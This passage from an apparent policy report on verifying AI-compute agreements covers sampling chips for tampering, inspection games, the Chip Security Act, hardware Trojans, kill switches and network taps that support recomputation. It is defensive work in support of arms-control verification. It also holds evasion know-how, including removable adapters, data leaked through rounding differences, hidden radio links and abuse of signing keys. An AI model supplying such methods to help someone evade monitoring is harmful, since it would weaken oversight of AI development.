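If each examination took one inspector two working days, examining every accelerator in a fleet of 100,000 would keep about 900 inspectors busy for a year. Examining a random sample takes much less work and can still show whether the owner has tampered with many of the chips. The sample size depends mainly on the share of chips the owner has altered and on d, the chance that an examination detects an altered chip.

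### The chance of exposing tampering

Suppose that a fleet has N chips, that the owner has tampered with K of them, and that the inspector examines n chips chosen at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Of these samples, C(N − K, n) contain no tampered chip. All samples are equally likely, so the chance of picking at least one tampered chip is

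1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n)

This is also the chance of exposing the tampering if the inspector recognises every altered chip. If the inspector recognises only a share d of them, each examination exposes tampering with a probability of about dK/N. For a sample that is small compared with the fleet, the chance that at least one examination succeeds is about

1 − (1 − dK/N)^n

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips have been tampered with and examinations are perfect (d = 1), the inspector needs 299 examinations for a 95% chance of exposing the tampering. (The exact formula gives 298.) If d is 0.5, the number doubles to 598. If the owner has tampered with only ten chips, the inspector needs about 25,900 examinations even when d is 1. The approximation is poor for a sample this large. It would give nearly 30,000, because it allows for the same chip being picked twice, which the inspector never does.

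The table shows how many examinations a 95% chance requires in a fleet of 100,000.

| Tampered chips | Examinations if d = 1 | Examinations if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (the Llama 3 cluster) | 18 | 36 |
| 2,048 (the DeepSeek V3 cluster) | 145 | 292 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 598 |
| 100 | About 2,950 | About 5,900 |
| 10 | About 25,900 | About 51,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible |

Sampling therefore catches tampering on the scale that a large training run needs, but usually misses an owner who has opened a handful of chips to steal a key or practise an attack. If each examination takes two working days, three inspectors could do 299 in a year, while 25,900 would take about 235 inspectors. The number of examinations needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the tampered share stays the same. In a fleet of a million chips with 10,000 altered, 299 examinations are again enough.

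The formulas also assume that the examinations fail independently. If inspectors overlook half of the altered chips at random, d is 0.5 and a larger sample makes up for the misses. But d could also be 0.5 because half of the possible attacks leave no mark. If the owner has used one of those attacks on every chip, inspectors would find nothing even if they examined the whole fleet.

Drawing whole racks takes less work than drawing single chips, but it can greatly reduce the chance of finding altered chips. Accelerators in a secret training run have to work closely together, so the altered ones probably sit side by side. A thousand of them would fill about 14 of the fleet's 1,389 racks, which hold 72 chips each. An inspector who drew four racks and examined all 288 chips in them would have only a 4% chance of finding any. Drawing 288 chips individually keeps the chance near 95%, but requires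 opening about 270 racks.

Sampling works best for finding a flaw that every chip shares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors may need to check a few randomly selected new chips against the agreed design, in case someone has built in a backdoor. If every chip has the backdoor, inspecting one is enough, provided the inspectors can recognise it.

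### Spreading the examinations over a year

An inspectorate that does all 600 of its yearly examinations in January will miss any tampering done later in the year. It could instead examine 50 chips a month, drawing a new random sample each time. If 1% of the chips are tampered with and examining a tampered chip always reveals the tampering (d = 1), each monthly sample has a 39.5% chance of including a tampered chip and exposing it. The cumulative chance of detection rises to 78% after three months, 95% after six and 99.8% after a year.

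The yearly figure is useful only if the tampering lasts all year or leaves permanent marks. A secret two-month training run would span only two monthly draws, which together would have a 63% chance of detecting the tampering. Later draws might still find the altered chips, but the owner would already have the trained model.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) writes that an inspector aims to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) models inspections at sites that store many identical items, and includes a critical time within which detection must occur. For accelerators, a natural choice is the time it takes to finish a forbidden training run. An inspectorate that wanted a 95% chance of detection within two months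 would need about 150 examinations a month instead of 50.

### Shavit's sampling plan

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the best-known plan for sampling AI chips. Firmware on each chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and record a hash, a short code that identifies the snapshot without revealing it. The snapshots would come at random times, since the owner could otherwise load fake weights just before each one. The owner would have to match every hash to the records of a permitted training run.

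To hide a run, an owner would have to hide or falsify the logs on every chip involved. Inspectors would therefore choose chips at random and either visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's serial number, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold it, then read its log and look for signs of tampering with the logging.

Shavit calculates the sample size from the computation that a forbidden run needs. Let H be the number of operations in the run, a the number that one chip performs in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips the owner has. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so their share of the fleet is H/(aTC). If each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it has taken at least one in a monitoring period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). To catch the run with probability p, the inspector must examine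 this many chips in each period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m/T

This is the earlier formula solved for n, with d replaced by the chance of a snapshot. That chance is 95% with one snapshot every ten days and a monitoring period of 30 days. The factor T_m/T is there because a long run spans several monitoring periods, and the inspector gets another draw in each.

For an owner with 100,000 H100s and a 90% chance of detection, Shavit gives these results:

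| Operations in the run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Chips to examine per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

Training more slowly would raise the owner's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because a slower run needs fewer chips but gives inspectors more chances to select each one. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the owner could have stopped before reaching it. The guarantee therefore covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, unless the inspectors set a lower threshold.

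Several owners could also share a forbidden run, each contributing a few chips. If ten companies with 100,000 chips each altered 100 of them, a sample of 299 at any one company would have only a 26% chance of including an altered chip. Shavit suggests treating all owners' chips as one fleet. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 examinations a year. If each inspector did 1,000 examinations a year, that would require 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 nuclear inspectors in 2021.

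An inspector who examines a thousand chips a year has less than two hours for each. That may be enough to read a log and check a seal, but not to look for a careful edit. At two working days per chip, the same plan would need about 2,100 inspectors. Shavit also expects most hardware attacks to leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide. That looks optimistic given the record of security seals. If d for an altered log were 0.5, the 771 examinations in the table would rise to about 1,460, which an inspectorate could still manage.

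Without activity logs, sampling can show that someone tampered with a chip, but not what an untampered chip has computed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that data-centre inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to reveal unauthorised training.

### Inspection games and the deterrence threshold

An owner deciding whether to tamper will try to guess what the inspector will do, and vice versa. Mathematicians have studied such contests, called inspection games, since the disarmament talks of the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field. It starts from an ordinary statistical test, such as whether a nuclear plant's books match its stocks, and adds an opponent who chooses the violation knowing how the test works.

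The simplest version has one decision. Let G be what the owner gains if the tampering stays hidden, L what the owner loses if inspectors expose it, and p the chance that they do. If the owner keeps the gain only when undetected, tampering brings (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, and so deters an owner who cares only about the average, when

p > G/(G + L)

If the owner's loss from being caught equals its gain from tampering undetected, the inspector needs a chance of detection above 50% to deter tampering. A loss nine times the gain lowers that threshold to 10%, and a loss one ninth of the gain raises it to 90%. If tampering with 1,000 chips gains the owner $30,000 per chip, or $30 million in total, a loss of $1.6 million is enough to deter it at a 95% chance of detection. A single monthly draw has a 39.5% chance of detection, so the loss would have to be $46 million.

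The threshold is too low if the owner keeps the gain after being caught, as when a trained model has already been copied. Tampering then brings the owner G − pL on average, so deterrence requires p > G/L. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter the owner. This is another reason to inspect often enough to catch a run before it ends.

A large enough penalty can also deter tampering that sampling would probably miss. Each altered chip adds about dn/N to the chance of exposure. If each is worth g to the owner, and the penalty is the same however many chips the inspectors find, then tampering with any number of chips loses money on average as long as

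L > gN/(dn)

With 299 perfect examinations in a fleet of 100,000 chips and g at $30,000, the penalty has to exceed about $10 million. If d is only 0.1, it has to exceed about $100 million, still a modest sum for a company that owns billions of dollars' worth of chips. But the rule depends on the gain growing with the number of chips. Someone who needs only one chip, for its signing key, has a 0.3% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be more than 330 times the value of the key.

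Over several months, the owner can learn from the inspector's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has m inspections to use over n periods and an owner who can count them. The inspector's best strategy is to decide at random whether to inspect in each period, with probabilities that depend on how many periods and inspections remain.

If an inspector can make one visit in 12 months and the penalty for a violation equals the reward, von Stengel's formula gives a 1/13 probability of visiting in the first month. If the visit hasn't happened yet, the probability rises to 1/12 in the second month and so on up to 1/3 in the eleventh, with any unused visit made in the twelfth. Even against this strategy, an owner planning one violation can expect 11/13 of the reward. With a penalty ten times the reward, the owner can still expect half the reward. The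 inspector does so badly because an owner who has seen the visit in March can cheat safely from April onwards.

Von Stengel's model assumes that an inspector can catch a violation only if it happens in the same period as the visit. Inspecting chips is easier in this respect, because a cut wire will still be there next year. The model is a better fit for tampering that the owner can undo, such as attaching an external device that disturbs the chip's power supply. In both cases the remedy is to keep the owner from ever seeing that the inspections have run out, for instance by making a fresh random draw every month regardless of what happened before.

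The theory also shows that the inspector gains from announcing its strategy, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If both sides choose in secret, the owner will sometimes risk a violation. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits publicly to a randomised schedule, the owner acts legally as long as inspections remain. A regulator should therefore publish the probability that it will examine any given chip and keep the result of each draw secret. The commitment has to be believable, which may be difficult for an inspectorate whose budget depends on the governments it inspects.

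### Drawing the sample

Neither side should be able to predict or influence which chips the draw selects. An owner who could would keep the altered chips out of it. An inspector who could might pick chips that hold a particular company's models in order to steal them, or take a bribe to avoid the altered ones. The two sides can share control of the draw like this:

1. They agree on a register of every chip's serial number and stop changing it.
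2. Each side secretly picks a long random number and sends the other a hash of it, so that neither can change its number later.
3. Once the inspectors are inside the data centre, both sides reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. A program that both have examined combines the two numbers and uses the result to select the serial numbers.

The selection is random if at least one side chose its number at random. The side that reveals last could work out which chips the draw would select and then refuse to reveal its number, so a refusal by the owner has to count as a failed inspection.

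Keeping the serial numbers secret matters even more than keeping the date secret. An owner who learns the 299 numbers a day early has to replace or repair only the altered chips among them, about three of the 1,000. If the owner learns only the date, all 1,000 have to be replaced or repaired, which is probably too much work for one day if their circuits were edited. But if the attack uses an adapter that takes half an hour to remove, 100 technicians could remove all 1,000 adapters in five hours. The notice therefore has to be shorter than the time it takes to undo the quickest attack on a large scale, and inspectors who live near the site may be the only ones who can arrive in time.

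### Missing and "failed" chips

The owner may be unable, or claim to be unable, to produce a chip that the inspectors have selected. If inspectors accept "it failed and we scrapped it", an owner with 1,000 altered chips will need that excuse only about three times in a sample of 299, which would not look odd in a fleet where 5% of the chips fail each year. A missing chip must therefore count against the owner. Shavit treats any refusal to cooperate the same way and compares it to withholding records in a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt.

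But honest owners lose chips too. If an honest owner has lost 0.1% of its chips, a sample of 299 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Treating one missing chip as proof of cheating would therefore wrongly condemn about a quarter of such owners. It seems better to record the missing chip as a failed examination and immediately draw a larger sample. If 20 more chips turned out to be missing, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

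Dead chips should stay on the register until an inspector has collected them. Examining them is also a good way to find altered chips. Suppose 5,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 fail in a year, and the owner hides another 1,000 that have been altered among them. One in six of the discarded chips is then altered, so an inspector who examined 17 of them at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The owner could burn the discarded chips, but inspectors would then have to count them as missing because there would be no remains to collect.

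An inspection plan also needs a next step if larger samples keep failing. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off AI hardware whenever the available methods could not give enough assurance about its use. Inspectors would then continually verify that it stayed off, in person or by other approved means. The threat of a shutdown would give owners a strong reason to keep good records.

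### What treaty inspectorates do

Nuclear and chemical inspectors rarely rely on sampling alone. According to Ansari, the IAEA combines accounts of declared nuclear material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The register of chips would serve the same purpose as those accounts. Missiles are more like accelerators because inspectors can count them individually, and Shavit points out that under the START treaties Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for the right to inspect American ones.

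In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in 33 arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. They used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that lists 99 compliance mechanisms from these agreements. The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

They found that the number of parties is closely linked to who inspects. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspect each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with many parties use the staff of an international institution 47.4% of the time, roughly ten times as often as two-party treaties.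 These institutions include the IAEA, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors.

Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. The IAEA has always-on cameras, seals and data links. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, such as tracking electricity use and chip exports. Inspectors would visit a site when something looked wrong or a member state asked for an inspection, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

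The figures show what the treaties provide for, so they are better evidence of what governments will accept than of what catches cheats. The proposed system also seems to need random inspections that continue even when nothing looks wrong, because a covert attacker will try hard not to cause anomalies and can easily prepare for routine visits. These inspections would cost little.

A country that suspects another of a violation can demand a "challenge inspection". Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that countries have historically not done so when a great power backed the violator. They therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. The monthly draw has the same advantage, because it selects chips without any government having to make an accusation.

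Staffing may be a problem, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap matters most for judging whether a model is dangerous. Checking serial numbers and seals takes trained technicians, and looking for an edited circuit takes failure-analysis experts, so an inspectorate for tampering would compete for staff mainly with chip companies.

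### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon have a law that allows inspections of exported AI chips. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The most recent full text is Republican congressman Bill Huizenga's proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, dated 28 June.

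Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. It does not have to be on the chip. The definition includes:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the customer's approved location;
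- periodic attestations by an American or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all the chips;
- location checks that measure a chip's response to a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce considers good enough.

An audit of this kind could use the same sampling formula, with missing chips in place of tampered ones. If 1% of a customer's chips have gone to a smuggler, asking to see 299 chips, picked at random by serial number, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Wasil and colleagues describe how the US State Department already makes comparable visits for weapons through its Blue Lantern programme, which checks buyers before it grants an export licence, before shipment and after delivery.

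Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic". It allows irregular intervals but does not require random or short-notice visits, and an owner who knows the date can move incriminating items off-site beforehand. Rehman was reading the committee's March version and claims no legal experience, but the June text has the same wording and the objection is sound. A smuggler's customer could borrow chips for audit day. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring random dates and serial numbers, which the definition allows.

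Rehman also complains that the bill permits but does not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Inspectors can't draw a random sample without a complete record, so keeping one matters as much as the audits.

The bill would require Commerce to assess ways to prevent people from tampering with the chips or disabling them, first within two years of enactment and then annually for three more. Commerce would have to consider each method's effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and how easily someone could defeat it. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the protections "at-scale", which is close to the repeat cost that determines whether circumvention is profitable. Commerce could then require the better mechanisms, but would have up to two more years to do so. Protection against tampering might therefore not become compulsory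 until about four years after enactment.

Even then, the bill would not direct Commerce to require anything that might hinder the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Permanently disabling a chip after an intrusion could well fall under the first exception. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to report signs of tampering, whereas the March version that Rehman quotes says "includes". Because the bill exempts chips inside the United States, it could not support domestic oversight of American AI developers.

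Industry has objected mainly to the tracking. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called it untested and possibly technically infeasible. Nvidia weakened that argument when it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. The announcement does not show whether such software would still work if an owner tampered with the chip. Companies worried about this could choose to be audited instead, if Commerce lets them. The bill also allows Commerce to waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

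By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, but the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final version with minimal changes. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

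## Whether to rely on tamper-resistant chips or on checks outside them

An inspector compares a chip with its factory record, so an inspection cannot reveal a flaw that the chip already had when it left the factory. This limitation matters little to a regulator who trusts the chip's maker. In a treaty between the United States and China, though, at least one side would depend on hardware that the other side's companies may have designed. Some researchers therefore want such a treaty to rely mainly on separate equipment that monitors the accelerators from outside.

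### Flaws planted before delivery

A hardware back door, or Trojan, is a hidden function that lets someone who knows about it bypass a chip's protections. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI cites a Trojan made by changing the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. It adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, and he considers it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also says that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

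An owner who attacks finished modules usually has to repeat at least part of the work on every chip, whereas a saboteur in the design office has to insert a flaw only once, because the factory reproduces it in every chip. The flaw may also be impossible to repair. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed defences against compromise during design and manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

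A state that controls the chip's maker could use the maker's firmware-signing key to issue an update that makes the module report falsely, so it may not need a back door in the circuits.

### Protecting the module against its auditors

A good tamper response works the same way against an honest owner looking for a back door as it does against a thief, so the more effective it is, the more the owner has to take on trust.

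Chip companies' practices make this worse. Security academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no bug bounty programme at the time. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, which could mean that Intel searches thoroughly or that outsiders had little chance to look. One interviewee knew of a laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source hardware because it is much easier to study.

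Publishing everything also carries a risk, since the owner can study the same documents to find a way to deceive the module. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details for outsiders to check and keeping others secret. Secrecy seems reasonable for the tests that a verifier runs on the evidence, because the verifier can change them every month. It is less convincing for circuits, because an owner with thousands of chips and a laboratory will eventually work out the circuits' layout.

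### Sabotage, kill switches and the H20

A mechanism that disables accelerators is dangerous if a hostile party controls it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes chips that stop working when their licences run out, so a hostile licence issuer could disable them without hacking, by issuing no more licences. If each licence lasted a month, the issuer could stop every such chip in a country within a month.

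China raised a similar worry about chips already on sale. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. TRT World reported that the regulator's statement mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technologies in Nvidia's products. Nvidia denied that evening that its chips had back doors or gave anyone remote access. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. The summons still put Nvidia in a difficult position, because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip has no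 back door.

Within a week, David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's position in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the company wanted to reassure regulators and the public. Reber argued that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and users could never remove. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's GPUs also run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a stolen shutdown command could do great harm.

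Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, but the objection is strong against any design that lets one party stop chips remotely. It is weaker against a tamper response that only sensors inside the device can trigger. Reber's example of the Clipper chip is better evidence that built-in controls can fail than that strangers will take them over, because Matt Blaze's attack let users block the FBI's access to their messages.

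The argument has since moved from kill switches to tracking. The Chip Security Act would not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches. In 2025 Reber contrasted hardware kill switches with optional software that the user controls, but Nvidia now plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use tracking software.

### How far the replies go

Defenders of chip-level security have answers to most of these objections. Rival states could agree on one open design, as simple as possible, and perhaps develop it together. Each side could send randomly chosen chips to a laboratory for destructive examination, to confirm that the factory had followed the design. The laboratory would check that the circuits match the published layout and that the layout matches the published logic.

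A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so stripping them away one by one is slow. Baker and colleagues point out that a laboratory with 100 copies of the chip could strip each to a different layer and scan them all at once. It could also examine only the security module. They cite work suggesting that such a targeted search may reveal even analogue Trojans, which are also hard to spot. But checking that a chip matches its design won't reveal a back door in the design itself. To rule that out, reviewers would need to prove mathematically that the logic does only what it should, which is practical only for small designs.

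If several parties had to sign each update, the maker couldn't change the firmware alone. Shutdowns could also require approval from several parties. Baker and colleagues describe a more cautious option, in which the owner's own chips issue the licences and the verifier only watches. The verifier would know how many accelerators were running but couldn't stop any, which removes most of the sabotage risk but also gives up enforcement.

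Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing processors from different manufacturers. This would also expose a back door in one of them, unless the suppliers had coordinated or bought the same flawed component. But only a handful of firms design and make leading accelerators, so the comparison is much more practical for a small monitoring device than for the accelerator itself.

Nearly all these replies work better for a small, simple device that several companies could make. This is a good reason to run the checks on a separate device instead of on the AI chip itself.

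### Cable taps and recomputation

The main alternative records what enters and leaves a data centre and later recomputes a random part of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the recording device, and Cankaya's overview describes the whole system. It works like this:

1. All traffic between the accelerators and the outside world passes through a gateway. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet in which the owner could hide a message, such as port numbers, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one. The owner and the verifier generate the replacement values jointly, much as they would draw chips for inspection.
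2. The gateway computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
3. Only the hashes go to the verifier, along an optical fibre. A splitter made of fused glass strands gives the owner a copy of the same light, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building.
4. The owner stores the traffic, with a list of what each part was (a model's answer to a user, for example).
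5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre. There are at least three, built from different parts, and the owner, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them.
6. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the claimed computation and checks whether it followed the rules, for instance by using an approved model.
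7. The verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the owner has failed the check. A computation that comes out differently could mean a false claim or a technical fault, so it leads to an investigation. Any discrepancy between the computers also leads to one.

Repeating a large model's work takes a powerful accelerator, and the verifier may not trust any accelerator. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted computer send the accelerator the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer. A compromised accelerator then can't copy that answer and can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

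Cankaya and colleagues calculate that just 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports 0.1% of the records, regardless of the amount of traffic.

The hardest problem is that AI models don't always give the same output twice, because accelerators round numbers differently depending on the order of the arithmetic. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the owner can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or word fragment). A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

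In his overview, Cankaya argues that calculations can be repeated exactly if the owner logs details such as the software version and how many requests the accelerator processed together. He has demonstrated this on a small model, with four billion parameters. DeepSeek has published software intended to make a much larger model's calculations repeatable with little loss of speed, so this leak may well be fixable.

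The device exists only as a design. A simulation in ordinary software handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, but nobody has combined it with the hashing and cross-checks.

Gateways also cannot monitor undeclared data centres, and they can only report computing, not stop it. A state that expels the inspectors can unplug the gateways and carry on computing, whereas chips that need licences would eventually stop working. Outside checks therefore work better against covert attackers than against open ones.

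### The physical protection that taps need

A gateway records everything that passes through it, but a single hidden radio link could bypass it and make it useless. Moving the checks off the chip therefore doesn't remove the need for physical security. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon achieve full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary, if ever, so he would use seals and PUFs only as extra layers.

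The verifier would have to continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also test randomly chosen splitters and other optical parts in a laboratory. These parts contain no processor, so they are much easier to check than a chip.

Power cables and radio waves can also carry data out. Cankaya thinks that filters, shielding and jamming could keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, though existing high-security power filters are mostly hand-built in small numbers. At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But a short answer from a secret calculation could leak in seconds, and no practical filter would prevent that.

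Covert work could also stay inside the building. To make this harder, the verifier could fill the memory of a group of servers with random data and ask for samples of it back, which leaves no room for a hidden model. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives, and the owner couldn't use the machines in the meantime.

The isolated computers need the strictest protection, because they handle the owner's models and some of the computers belong to the verifier. Even a leak of a few bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks, which would be far easier to guard than a data centre. Cankaya lists some basic questions as still open, including how to power the taps and the computers securely.

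The number of devices to protect would also fall. With one tap for every few hundred accelerators, a cluster of 100,000 would need a few hundred taps. This looks like the approach's biggest practical advantage, provided the guards and sensors around the building are good enough.

### Six layers that can fail separately

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification:

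| Layer | How it could expose a violation | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips sign records of what they ran | A back door, a stolen key or a physical attack |
| Network taps | Traffic does not fit the declared work | A hidden link, or encryption without access to the keys |
| Analogue sensors | Power use is too high for the declared work | A violation smaller than the measurement error |
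| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports it | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another | Well-prepared liars |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Good counterintelligence |

The argument for using both on-chip and external checks, even if neither is reliable, is that an attack that defeats one may not defeat the other. A back door in an accelerator can falsify the chip's own records without changing a power meter's readings, and a radio link that bypasses a network tap does not falsify those records. The two kinds of check can also interfere with each other, because encryption that protects data between chips can prevent a tap from reading it.

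The layers back each other up only when they cover the same kind of violation. An owner needs only one way to cheat, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by its weakest part. Suppose three layers each miss 30% of secret training runs in known data centres. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of those runs escape all three. But if intelligence agencies are the only check on undeclared data centres and miss 60% of them, an owner who wants to cheat will build one, and the system's miss rate will be 60%.

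### When miss rates multiply

Let a be the chance that one layer misses a violation and b the chance that another misses it. The chance that both miss it is

a × (the chance that the second misses it, given that the first has)

The chance that both layers miss is the product of their individual miss rates only if the misses are independent. If each layer misses 20% of the time, both miss 4% of the time when the misses are independent and 12% when the correlation between them is 0.5. If the same weakness causes every miss, both miss 20% of the time and the second layer adds nothing.

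Average miss rates can mislead even more when the owner chooses the attack. In both invented cases below, each layer misses half the attacks on average, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. The two layers are assumed to fail independently once the owner has picked an attack.

| Case | Attack | Chip check misses | Tap misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different weaknesses | A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
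| Different weaknesses | B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Shared weakness | C | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shared weakness | D | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Either attack succeeds only 9% of the time when the safeguards have different weaknesses, but when they share a weakness, the owner chooses attack C and succeeds 81% of the time.

Shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident. The chip and the tap might use the same supplier's processor, or the same guards might protect both. Every technical check would miss a mistake in the list of approved models. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if a government frightens its employees enough.

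Some dependence between the layers helps the verifier, however. Altering thousands of chips takes many people, so the attacks that defeat the chip layer may be the most likely to produce a whistleblower. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed, which would weaken all three layers that depend on personnel.

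Adding layers increases false alarms, just as adding sensors does. A cosmic ray that flips one bit can look like cheating, and a verifier's machine could be rigged to leak a bit of information by failing. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate and how to investigate the rest.

Nobody seems to have measured how often the chip check and the tap fail together, and testing them separately would not show this. A red team should attack both at once, after practising on copies as a state would. If each missed 20 of 100 attempts and their failures were independent, both would miss the same attempt about four times. If that happened 12 times, the designers should look for a shared weakness before multiplying the two miss rates to estimate how often both would fail.
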